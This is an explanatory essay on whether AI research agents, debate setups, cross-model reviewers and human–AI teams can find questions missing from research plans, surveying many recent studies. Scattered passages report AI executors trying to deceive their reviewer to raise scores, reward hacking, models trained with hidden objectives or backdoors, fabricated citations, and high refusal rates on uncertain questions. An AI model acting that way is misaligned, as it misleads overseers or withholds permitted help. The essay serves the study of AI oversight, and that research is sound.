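Correlated answers are only indirect evidence about correlated omissions, because in all these studies people wrote the questions and the models answered them. Two models might give the same wrong answers yet propose quite different questions of their own, or they might answer differently but overlook the same things. The usual explanations for correlated errors, similar training text and similar preferences, are also reasons to expect correlated omissions, but we can't infer from them how strong the correlation is.

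A hiring experiment by Kim and colleagues comes a little closer, because the models had to choose among candidates. Each of 20 simulated firms picked an AI model at random, used it to rank applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had chosen independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews, but about 20% received none. Similar models repeatedly passed over the same people, much as similar researchers might pass over the same questions. But some of these applicants may have been poor candidates whom good judges would also have agreed to leave out.

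### Which ideas AI agents pursue

Experiments in which AI agents choose their own approach give more direct evidence. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the Anthropic experiment in which agents researched a single alignment problem. The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers.

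Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each could run its own experiments, and they shared findings and code. The researchers had suggested a different, deliberately vague starting point to each agent, such as looking at the strong model's internal workings or changing how much weight each training example received. The agents' best result was 0.97.

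The researchers also ran nine agents without separate starting points. These agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the researchers, according to Anthropic.

To measure the variety of ideas, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, such as combining several models, filtering the training data, or "self-training", in which a model learns from its own predictions. At each stage they calculated the Shannon entropy of the agents' choices, which measures how evenly the agents were spread across the families. The entropy is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family, 1.58 bits if they divide evenly among three, and 3.17 bits if each works in a different one. It fell sharply when the agents had identical starting points, as they concentrated on a few families, especially self-training,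 but not when their starting points varied.

The agents could read each other's findings, so some may have copied an early success. They were also all trying to raise the same score, which gives agents a reason to choose similar approaches, as it does teams racing on similar projects. But copying can't be the whole explanation. While developing the system, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any agent had results to copy, and those ideas also leaned towards self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the imbalance but didn't remove it.

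So the variety in the successful team came partly from the people who wrote the starting points. This worked well for a problem that people had chosen and already knew several ways to approach. It is less promising for finding a question nobody has considered, because whoever writes the starting points has to know roughly where to send the agents. People also chose the problems for the later study of ten measurable alignment failures.

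Running a team again may not bring in new ideas either. Other researchers have found that separate reruns of automated alignment projects tend to settle on the same strategies and fail in the same ways. In one project, the agents reached the highest possible score almost at once and invented harder tests. A second team, with one agent fewer, did the same. In another project, the agents had to gather evidence that people who work on AI safety were adopting Claude's opinions. Two teams using different versions of Claude each decided to calculate how much of the code in a well-known testing tool Claude had written, though nobody had suggested it. The idea was imaginative, but the second team added nothing by coming up with it again.

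### What agents explore without a score

The agents in these experiments mostly had a score to improve. Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, instead gave 16 agents data on three kinds of cancer and asked them to find something new and important. All the agents used GPT-4o, but each had its own expertise and style, such as a preference for exploring or for refining earlier work.

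In one version of the experiment, each agent worked alone and could see only its own past results. Despite their different instructions, the agents gradually converged on a small group of genes, and almost half of their findings overlapped substantially. In the other version, the agents could look up accepted findings, invite each other to collaborate, and review each other's work. They explored a wider range of genes, and their 25 highest-rated findings included no duplicates. A specialist rated these findings as newer and better than those of the agents that worked alone.

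Contact made these agents more varied, whereas Anthropic's agents converged despite sharing their work. One likely reason is that these agents' reviewers gave marks for originality, and only the better half of each round's papers entered the archive. An agent could therefore gain by finding out what others had done and doing something else, as the mavericks do in Weisberg and Muldoon's simulation. Anthropic's agents gained only by raising the score, and copying a successful method is a good way to do that. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Their experiment was also limited because one specialist did the main ratings, and all the agents worked from the same data, so none could pursue a question that needed a different kind of measurement.

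Station, the system in Du and Chung's *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), has six agents that use models from three developers: three use Gemini 3.1 Pro, two use Claude Opus 4.8 and one uses GPT-5.5. Each agent chooses its own direction, runs experiments, and can read what the others have written. Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions from three recent machine-learning papers, without the results or internet access. They divided each paper's findings into about ten parts and counted how many the agents rediscovered.

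The agents had to work out for themselves which smaller questions to ask, so the share of findings they recovered comes close to a measure of coverage. They recovered 62.7% on average, while two other systems recovered between 14% and 21%. But those systems also organise their agents differently, so the gap doesn't show that mixing developers caused the improvement.

Agents running on models from three developers still tended to miss the same kinds of finding. They favoured easier questions and often failed to build on what they had found. One paper explained how a type of neural network remembers and forgets information over time. The agents often tried to improve the network's memory instead, which gave them a clear number to raise, and they recovered only 42% of that paper's findings. Du and Chung compare this preference for easier questions to the streetlight effect, the habit of searching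 where it is easiest to look. They added a supervisor agent that made the others stick to their plans, and regular pauses in which each agent had to consider whether a human expert would find its work important. When they removed both on one task, the share of findings recovered fell from 76% to 58%.

The agents also proposed questions that the original researchers had not pursued. For one task, an author of the original paper, on which Chung had also worked, rated 24 of these proposals and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought they focused too much on minor details that would reveal little about the main question. This is probably true of most of them, given how often the agents chose easy problems. But only one person rated the proposals, and an author may undervalue questions that challenge the paper's assumptions.

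## AI agents that argue for rival theories

AI agents that all try to raise the same score tend to converge on the same ideas. Giving each agent a different theory to defend might keep their ideas different. It might also make adversarial collaboration much faster and cheaper than it was for the Cogitate researchers.

### Three theories without their theorists

In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) replaced the opposing scientists with agents that run on large language models. Their test case was how people learn to sort things into categories, a question on which psychologists have several well-developed theories.

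Suppose a child is learning which animals are birds. According to the Generalized Context Model (GCM), she compares each new animal with the ones she remembers. According to RULEX, she looks for a simple rule, such as "birds fly", and memorises exceptions like penguins. According to SUSTAIN, she starts with one rough cluster of birds and adds another when an animal surprises her.

Each agent starts with one theory's claims. A verbal claim doesn't predict how often people will put a given item in a given category, so a program called GeCCo uses a language model to turn the claim into one or more working computer models. The system then calculates where the models' predictions differ and gives the agents a summary. Each agent proposes experiments that would distinguish its theory from the others, and the system discards badly formed proposals.

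To choose among the rest, the system calculates each experiment's expected information gain, which is how much the result should reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right. Suppose it considers the three theories equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 1.58 bits. In one experiment, two theories predict that people will choose category A and the third predicts B. There is a two-thirds chance of A, which would leave two theories and 1 bit of uncertainty, and a one-third chance of B, which would leave none. The expected gain is

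1.58 − (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Real predictions are probabilities, so the gains are usually smaller, but the principle is the same. If all three theories predict A, the experiment has an expected gain of zero.

The system records the predictions, runs the most informative experiment, and gives more weight to the theories that predicted the result best. The agents then interpret the result and criticise each other's interpretations. They may revise their models' parameters and secondary claims before the next cycle. After the last cycle, the system assesses which theory the results and the debate best support.

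Chandramouli and colleagues tested this on simulated participants. For each theory, they generated answers from an established model of it and checked whether the system identified that theory as the true one. They also made some answers random, at four rates from zero to 40%, to simulate lapses in attention.

With no random answers, the system always found the true theory. It reliably identified GCM at every noise level and SUSTAIN at all but the highest. But its accuracy on RULEX fell quickly, and once more than a tenth of the answers were random, it could no longer identify RULEX as the true theory and a false one came out ahead.

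Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo is better at writing models in the style of GCM and SUSTAIN. If so, the agent defending RULEX was arguing for a poor version of its theory. Alternatively, random answers may hurt a theory of sharp rules more than one of gradual resemblance, and the simulation can't separate the two explanations. The first would be more worrying for coverage, because a theory could lose just from being badly expressed by the software.

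The bigger limitation is that the true theory was always one of the three being compared. The system can invent models and experiments, but researchers supply the theories, and the agents revise only what Lakatos would call the protective belt. If people sorted things in a fourth way, the system would probably favour whichever of the three came closest.

Its method of choosing experiments would make this mistake harder to discover. A result that none of the theories predicted would be the best sign that one was missing, but the system assigns no value to an experiment for which they all predict the same result. The simulated participants couldn't produce an unpredicted result either, because they did only what one of the theories said they would. Kahneman and Hertwig discovered the importance of fillers because real people reacted to them in a way that neither man had expected.

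Chandramouli and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and plan to replace the simulated participants with a more powerful simulator of human behaviour, and eventually with real people. An easier next step would be to leave out the true theory and test whether the system detects that none of the others fits.

### A reviewer from another model family

Most automated research systems start with a topic rather than rival theories, then search the literature, form hypotheses, run experiments and write a paper. Some developers add a critic, because a model that reviews its own work may repeat its mistakes.

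*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source system for machine-learning research in which one model, the executor, does the work and another reviews it. The recommended reviewer comes from a different model family, so a GPT model might review a Claude model's work. Models from different developers still share many errors, but Yang, Li and Li expect their criticisms to vary more than those of a single model.

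The executor gives the reviewer an objective and the locations of the relevant files, but no summary, so that the reviewer judges the work rather than the executor's account of it. Depending on the settings, the reviewer reads only the manuscript, the manuscript and results, or all the code and output. It can start each round with no memory of the last, which guards against confirmation bias, or remember its earlier objections and check whether the executor has dealt with them.

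The reviewer scores the work and lists things to fix, but can't change the work itself. The executor makes the revisions. By default, the process ends when the score passes 6 out of 10 and the executor has dealt with every critical point, or after four rounds. Yang and colleagues found that executors try to deceive the reviewer to raise the score quickly, so they added audits that compare the paper's claims with the raw results. A failed audit doesn't stop the project, but the system can't mark the affected claim as fully supported.

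The evidence that the reviewer helps is thin. In one overnight run of about eight hours, the system went through four rounds, ran more than 20 experiments and dropped claims that its evidence didn't support. The reviewer's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5, but the executor had been revising the paper to satisfy that same reviewer. Yang and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that a reviewer from another model family is better than one from the same family.

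They have outlined a controlled test that would give different pairs of models at least a dozen paper drafts and count the problems each pair found. This would be a useful test of verification but would reveal little about coverage, because someone has already chosen the question by the time a draft exists.

ARIS also uses a reviewer to help refine a research idea before any experiments. It keeps a record of rejected ideas so that later sessions don't repeat them. This saves effort, but if an idea failed because of a coding mistake, the record could keep the system away from a good question for a long time.

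### Assigned roles

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) instead gives different roles to agents that can all run on the same model. Before any experiments, an "innovator" proposes risky hypotheses, a "pragmatist" considers whether they are feasible, and a "contrarian" looks for weaknesses. A "synthesizer" combines their views into two to four hypotheses to test. After the experiments, an optimist, a sceptic and a methodologist discuss the results in the same way.

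Unlike most reviewers, the contrarian can object before the system commits to a hypothesis. But by the time it does, the system has already chosen a topic, searched the literature and listed the gaps it found there. The contrarian also can't veto anything, since the synthesizer decides which objections to act on.

Liu, Qiu and colleagues tested the system on ten topics with and without the debates, running each version three times per topic and keeping the best result. The average quality score was 5.62 out of 10 with the debates and 4.25 without them. Three papers were good enough to accept with the debates, compared with one without them. This is better evidence than the single ARIS run. But they removed both debates together, so we can't tell how much the contrarian contributed, or whether the debate about hypotheses mattered more than the one about results. The benchmark also supplied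 the research question for each topic, so a better score could not have come from choosing a better question.

The number of debaters also affected how diverse the hypotheses were. With two, the discussion became a simple argument for and against, and the hypotheses were 23% less diverse than with three. Five debaters used 67% more text than three, but their hypotheses were only 8% more diverse because the extra agents mostly repeated the others.

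The debate can miss a flawed plan. On one topic, the system had to compare ways of using a small dataset to choose between models. Working without human help, it accepted a plan without checking whether the methods would give different results, and all eight reported zero bias. An automatic check warned about this, but the run continued. The paper passed the check on its numbers because they were real measurements, even though they couldn't be used to compare the methods.

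In another run, with scripted human guidance, the contrarian asked the crucial question it had not asked before, whether the design could detect meaningful differences. The final paper scored 8 instead of 4, but the guidance had also told the system to check for differences, so the contrarian may not deserve much of the credit.

### Reviews that accept the premise

Many systems have no separate critic, and the agent reviews its own work. Fei, Liu and colleagues examined 800 such projects in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026). They built 100 tasks from scientific papers and gave agents the background and an unresolved problem, but not the paper's conclusions. Eight combinations of AI model and software attempted every task and had to review their own reports at the end.

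The most common failure, in 82.5% of the projects, was that an agent found a serious flaw in its own work and did not fix it. In one project, an agent claimed that its simple forecasting method had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. The agent wrote in its own review that the network was almost certainly broken and the finding therefore "uninterpretable", but it left the claim in the abstract.

An AI judge classified the failures and, across all types, agreed well with human experts on a sample of 50 projects. Fei and colleagues are less confident in the categories that require judging an agent's reasoning, including this one. Even a much lower figure would suggest that a better critic would often not help unless somebody also made the agent respond. GiveWell had a similar problem with questions its staff already knew about.

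Two other cases are closer to the problem of a missing question. In one, the task was about two historical studies of the same family, the later of which explained the family's behaviour by heredity. The agent took its main thesis, about the role of the studies' diagrams, from the paper behind the task. In its review, it admitted it hadn't shown that the diagrams caused the change in interpretation, but it never asked whether the thesis itself was sound. It received full marks because its conclusion matched the paper's.

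In the other case, an agent read a paper about diagnosing battery wear from voltage, then decided to study how operating conditions affect wear. When its hypothesis failed, it looked for another explanation within the same approach. Its review found a minor fault but again did not address whether this was the right question. Fei and colleagues say the agent had answered "a question nobody asked".

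That criticism depends partly on treating the original paper's question as the right one, and an agent that found a better question might receive the same criticism. Still, one agent followed its source too closely and the other strayed from its source, and neither raised the issue when reviewing its own work. These two examples don't show how often this happens.

Fei and colleagues point out that an outside program could refuse to accept a report until the agent fixed the flaws it had admitted. No such rule would work for an alternative the agent had never considered, because its records would contain nothing to compare with the report. They didn't test whether a separate reviewer, like the one in ARIS, would do better.

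### Debate before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. A judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone might recognise it once an opponent points it out. Developers could train the systems by rewarding the winner, in the hope that telling the truth is the best way to win.

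In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026).

Carro, Mester and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and several AI judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar science and technology such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single AI argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions. The table gives some of the results.

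| Judge | What happened | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person | Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Group of people | Debate, then a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Debate helped the human judges, but individually they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Carro and colleagues describe the improvement on related points as a transfer of the benefit, but it could easily be due to chance. The AI judges started with much higher scores, and debate helped some of them and harmed others.

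In the group experiments, AI judges discussed a debate before settling on an answer. When the judges were all the same model, a minority with the right answer switched more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even when the correct judges had been more confident. In groups of different models, the wrong minority switched more often. A reviewer who alone notices a missing question may therefore do better among colleagues that run on different models.

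Other recent work examines debate as a training method. Reward hacking is when a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds less of it with debate than with standard training on an AI judge's feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reports a benefit. But Carro and colleagues mention an experiment in which debaters improved at mathematics and also learned to exploit their judge, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that biases undermine the method.

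### Debating what a plan leaves out

In all these debates, the judge chose between answers to a question somebody had already set, but nobody can list all the questions a research plan omits. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* proposes extending the method to "fuzzy" tasks, which have no automatic measure of success. Judging whether a research plan is broad enough would be one such task.

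The obvious format is to have two AI systems each write a plan and argue about which is better. Each would have a good reason to point out what the other had left out, but both could keep quiet about a gap they had noticed in both plans. If one of them saw that neither plan tested the invented laboratory's model on long jobs, mentioning it wouldn't help that system win, because the criticism would apply equally to its own plan.

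A critic with no plan of its own would not have this problem, so the two systems could instead take the roles of McQueen and Müller's critic and advocate. The critic would name a question that the plan omits. The advocate could reply that another test already covers it, or that the laboratory would release the model regardless of the answer. The judge would then have a narrow dispute to settle.

The judge would still have no correct answer to compare with, so a critic rewarded for persuading the judge might learn to propose alarming questions instead of important ones. Rewarding the critic in two stages, as with human critics, would help here too. The laboratory could base the reward on small trials of the questions the judge accepted, and sometimes test a rejected one.

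Carro and colleagues used two copies of one model, which is sensible when both answers are already given, because neither side has an advantage in skill. It is a poor choice for finding what a research plan leaves out, since a copy of the model that wrote the plan would probably miss the same things.

The laboratory could test its critic and judge before relying on the method. It could take an old plan that left out a question whose omission later caused problems, check that the models had not read about the outcome in training, and run the debate many times. It should count separately how often the critic names the missing question and how often the judge accepts it, to see whether to replace the critic, the judge or both.

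## AI systems and human–AI teams searching for missing questions

GiveWell ran something close to such a test by accident in 2025, when it tried using AI models to criticise its own research. It couldn't spare the staff to review every program it funds as thoroughly as it had reviewed its top charities, and it wanted to know whether a model could find problems its researchers had not considered.

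### GiveWell's trial

At first, GiveWell staff gave models one of its published reports and asked for criticism. The models often repeated concerns the report already discussed, or made academic points that didn't affect the estimates. Between May and September 2025, GiveWell developed a longer procedure through trial and error and with advice from people who had more experience with AI.

One AI model searched the academic literature and wrote a summary of 15 to 20 pages. Staff gave a second model this summary, the published report and internal documents such as grant approvals and transcripts of calls with experts. They prompted it to write 20 to 30 critiques without filtering them, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how much each would affect the program's cost-effectiveness, and keep the best 15. According to GiveWell, the prompt also included questions meant to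 elicit less obvious ideas, such as why somebody from the community would say the program won't work. Researchers then read the results and chose which critiques to pursue.

GiveWell tried this with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 Pro. It had the impression that ChatGPT's critiques were the most consistently useful. Each of the six research areas took about 75 minutes of human time, about an hour of which researchers spent reading the output. The human review had taken far longer.

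This table counts the critiques that GiveWell considered worth pursuing. "Already known" means that staff had already identified the problem, but the documents they gave the models did not mention it.

| Research area | Critiques generated | New to staff | Already known | Total worth pursuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorinating water | about 15 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Treating acute malnutrition | about 25 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
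| Syphilis screening and treatment | about 15 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Seasonal malaria drugs | three sets | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Bed nets | about 15 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All areas | | 6 | 11 | 17 |

GiveWell found about 85% of the critiques unhelpful because they would hardly affect its conclusions or misunderstood its work. The table is consistent with this, as 14 of about 85 critiques were worth pursuing in the five areas where GiveWell gives the number generated. By December 2025, its informal impression was that about 30% were relevant, but it had not repeated the trial systematically.

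One of the new critiques was about children with acute malnutrition. Programs weigh them on admission, when they are thinnest, and again when they leave, so some would have gained weight without treatment. GiveWell agreed that this probably inflates its estimate of the benefit, though other benefits it doesn't count may partly offset this. Another critique was that better housing might explain some of the fall in malaria that GiveWell attributes to bed nets. GiveWell didn't expect the AI critiques to lead to major changes in its grants. The six new questions are only possible gaps until someone finds out whether the answers would change a decision.

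The models were most useful on topics with a lot of published research that GiveWell had not yet reviewed closely. They pointed to studies on syphilis that staff did not know about, but added little on bed nets, which GiveWell had researched thoroughly. Phillips, a GiveWell researcher, agreed with a commenter that the models are much better at finding and summarising information than at original thought. He found it useful to have them look for differences between GiveWell's reports and the published literature. This method will tend to find questions that somebody outside GiveWell has already asked.

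The models also invented evidence. One critique, that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water, cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that don't exist. GiveWell still thought the question worth investigating, and would have missed it by rejecting every critique with a false citation.

### The eleven known questions

The eleven critiques that staff already knew about are better evidence than the six new ones of how well a model can find gaps, because someone has to judge whether a new question matters and may get it wrong. People had already decided that the eleven deserved attention, and the models raised them without having seen them in the documents. While the models were criticising the program for seasonal malaria drugs, a human team was separately reviewing its monitoring and costs, so GiveWell could see whether both raised the same issues.

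A commenter objected that the models might have read GiveWell's own discussion of these problems online and repeated it. GiveWell replied that the critiques weren't in its public writings on those topics. Other people have written about some of them, though. The World Health Organization's guidelines on drinking water, for example, discuss the harmful by-products of chlorination. A model deserves credit for applying those guidelines to GiveWell's programs, as a human critic would. But the trial can't show whether a model would find a question that nobody has written about.

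It also can't show how often the models fail, because GiveWell counted only the known problems that the models found. The models found nearly all the known problems missing from the documents if there were 12, but only a tenth if there were 110.

### Withholding questions on purpose

A laboratory could turn this accident into a proper test. Suppose the invented laboratory has a list of 20 questions whose answers changed its decisions about earlier models. It takes an old research plan, deletes those questions and every passage that hints at them, and asks a critic what the plan leaves out.

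If the critic names 12 of the 20, its success rate is 60%. The laboratory lacked this figure when it wanted to know how much to conclude from a search that finds nothing. With only 20 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. If this critic searched and found nothing, the chance that a decisive question is missing would therefore fall from 50% to somewhere between 39% and 16%. This range is wide, but it is a better guide than the critic's own confidence.

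The laboratory must also limit the length of the critic's list, since a critic that names thousands of questions will probably include most of the 20. Somebody who doesn't know who wrote each list should decide which entries match, though this won't always be easy. For example, "Does the model's work get worse over time?" is close to the question about permissions on long jobs, but it might not lead anyone to test permissions.

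The laboratory should then give the same plan to a copy of the model that wrote it, a model from another developer and a group of people, and compare the questions each finds. Suppose the copy finds 9 of the 20 questions. The other model finds 10, but the copy also found 7 of these, so the two models together find 12. The people find only 8, but the copy found just 3 of these, so the copy and the people together find 14. The people are therefore the better addition to the copy, despite having the lowest score. This comparison would directly measure how often critics miss the same questions, while studies of wrong answers provide only indirect evidence.

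The main weakness of the test is that people can withhold only questions they know. A critic might find 60% of those and none of the questions that nobody has thought of. Testing critics on past mistakes can partly address this. GiveWell could give a critic the documents from its 2023 review and see whether the critic raises the possible publication bias in the vitamin A evidence, which the human reviewers missed. But GiveWell has since published an account of the episode, so the critic would have to be a model whose training data ended before then.

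### Experiments with some of the same ingredients

Other researchers have hidden something in a model and asked people to find it. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams who did not know the objective investigate the model. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two similar neural networks, one on data that contained a hidden harmful behaviour. The two performed almost equally well on ordinary data, and a second team had to work out which was compromised. Methods that attacked the networks with specially designed inputs always identified the compromised network, but they relied on hints from the first team. Other methods gave mixed results.

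The researchers in both studies knew the answer, so they could tell when an investigation failed. But looking for a fault in a model is narrower than looking for a question missing from a plan. The team in the second study also knew that one of the two networks was bad, whereas a critic of a research plan doesn't know whether anything important is missing.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) tests something more like spotting an omission. Researchers deleted parts of documents and asked models what was missing. The models did poorly, especially when less was missing, but did much better when a placeholder marked each deletion. Models have improved since mid-2025, so the scores are out of date. But a research plan also has no placeholder where a question is missing, and often only one omission matters.

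Deleting a question from the documents also doesn't delete it from a model's memory. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tests whether models can tell open research questions from ones already studied. Astra, an OpenAI model, described 45% of the studied questions as studied even when its materials did not include the paper that answered them. It would presumably also recognise some of the laboratory's withheld questions if anyone had published on them.

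The same experiments show a problem with GiveWell's instruction to check that each critique is new. When the materials included the paper that an open question came from, Astra called the question open only 30% of the time and otherwise hedged. In another experiment, the researchers made up questions by combining real scientific terms, and models implied that somebody had already studied 1% of the nonsensical questions, 7% of the far-fetched ones and 19% of the plausible ones. A model that drops critiques for not being new may therefore be most likely to drop the sensible ones. When the researchers asked for a separate judgment, the models identified more than nine in ten of these questions as open, so the results depend heavily on how an organisation asks about novelty.

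Unlike these tests, the automated method described in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) lets a model search freely for neglected subjects. The researchers compared it with garak, a tool that probes models for weaknesses in set categories. Their method found weaknesses in six of those categories that garak had missed, and more than 8,000 outside them, in subjects such as systems of etiquette and claims that something doesn't exist. A search like this doesn't depend on a list written in advance, but somebody still has to decide which findings would change a decision. GiveWell's researchers needed about an hour to read 15 critiques, and at that rate 8,000 findings would take them more than 500 hours.

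### An outside rebuild of the trial

*GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* argues that GiveWell's AI red-teaming trial disappointed because a single prompt was given too much to do. Responding to GiveWell's invitation, its author built a system in which AI agents work in stages and tried it on water chlorination.

One agent divides the subject into topics. A separate investigator takes each topic, along with a note of what GiveWell has already adjusted for, and proposes critiques. A verifier checks every factual claim and citation. Another agent changes the relevant numbers in GiveWell's spreadsheet to see how much they matter. Two agents then argue over each critique, and a final agent writes the summary. The run cost about $30.

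The investigators produced 31 critiques. The verifier passed 30, and 28 of the 31 (about 90%) survived the argument. The author warned that this may mean the filters were too permissive. The rate isn't comparable with GiveWell's 15%, because GiveWell's researchers decided which critiques were useful in their trial, while other AI agents decided in the rebuild. The system's inputs also included GiveWell's published AI critiques, so a problem that appears in both lists isn't an independent discovery.

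Two readers raised other objections. One asked whether GiveWell's analysis might have been in the model's training data. The author answered that the training data ended earlier and that the system had also found things GiveWell had not. The other pointed out that GiveWell had used GPT while the rebuild used Claude, so the difference in models might explain the improvement. The author thought any decent model would have done as well, but showing this would require running both procedures on the same model.

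The design addresses one problem from GiveWell's trial. The investigators can propose a question without citing a source, so they have less reason to invent citations. However, a question that nobody has studied may have no supporting evidence, and a strict verifier could reject it for that reason.

Phillips replied that GiveWell had since built its own system of several agents. Most act as different critics, and others check the quality of the results. He said the system performed better than the original method but gave no figures.

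### Agents against 28 human researchers

Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, published in August 2026, had a much clearer measure of success than GiveWell's trial. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce one failure at a time, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small AI model. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each training run took about 30 minutes.

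The researchers measured each failure with three to five benchmarks. A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. They combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes a root, so an agent could not do well by ignoring one benchmark. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scores 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 60%.

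The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking. They also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never worked on and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas, which covered seven of the ten failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it.

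They also gave 30 new teams of agents a human idea to start from, but these did no better than 30 teams that chose their own direction. Giving each of five agents a different human idea did not help either, although varied starting points had made a large difference in Anthropic's earlier experiment. The agents converged heavily on published methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. A wider range of ideas was not associated with higher scores.

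On a problem with good benchmarks, then, agents may need little variety or human direction. But Chen and colleagues chose the problems themselves. They picked widely studied failures that a released model might plausibly show, and they accepted a benchmark only after extensive checks. They suggest that in future people should choose or build the benchmarks while agents search for promising methods.

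All five of the invented laboratory's tests have rough counterparts among the ten failures, which include privacy violations, social bias and concealing uncertainty, but the question about long jobs has none. Chen and colleagues say that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, which would make them much slower to study than anything in their experiment. They also note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. Agents then have no score to improve. Anthropic gives political bias as an example of a failure that the study did not measure.

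The checks for side effects were similarly limited. They covered only general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following, so a method could have damaged another ability without anybody noticing.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its work closed 65% of the gap on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version. Chen and colleagues warn that the result applies only to those ten failures. The two versions could score nearly the same on the audit and still differ greatly in ways nobody has thought to measure.

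Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict new failures in AI models. It would learn from past generations, using only what researchers knew about one generation to predict the failures they found in the next. In effect, this is a withheld-question test that uses questions researchers actually missed at the time. The model would have few generations to learn from, though, and the next failure may not resemble earlier ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that the predictions could help researchers decide which failures to build tests for first.

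### Companies that test each other's models

If people are going to choose the problems, two rival teams could choose separately, each with its own AI agents. In the nearest case so far, in the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) published its own on the same day.

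Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help people do harm, and abilities that could help a model undermine safety tests. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the other models to cooperate with misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, behaved best. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of the questions they were uncertain about. o3 and o4-mini answered more often but made up more facts.

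Each company therefore learned something about its own models from a rival's tests, although it may already have known about the problem and accepted it. The result on uncertain questions also showed a disagreement about priorities. Claude does better on a test that counts only false answers, while OpenAI's models do better on one that counts unanswered questions. A company that ran only one of these tests might not notice that it had chosen one priority over the other.

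According to VentureBeat, both companies also found that the reasoning models resisted attempts to trick them, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Two sets of tests support this conclusion better than one, if the companies designed them separately.

Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, which OpenAI had not tested for before its GPT-4o update that April. A rival running the same tests before the update's release might have caught the problem. But the exercise used only models that were already public, so it could not affect their release.

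*Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (ETCentric) also explains that both companies looked for the most worrying things a model might do if it had the chance, and did not try to recreate real-world conditions. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to make sure that results are informative much beyond the specific settings tested. NPR also reports that outside evaluators can think of new ways to probe a model, because they bring a different perspective and specialist knowledge. The joint exercise did bring in new tests, but a problem that appears only after days of ordinary office work could have escaped both companies.

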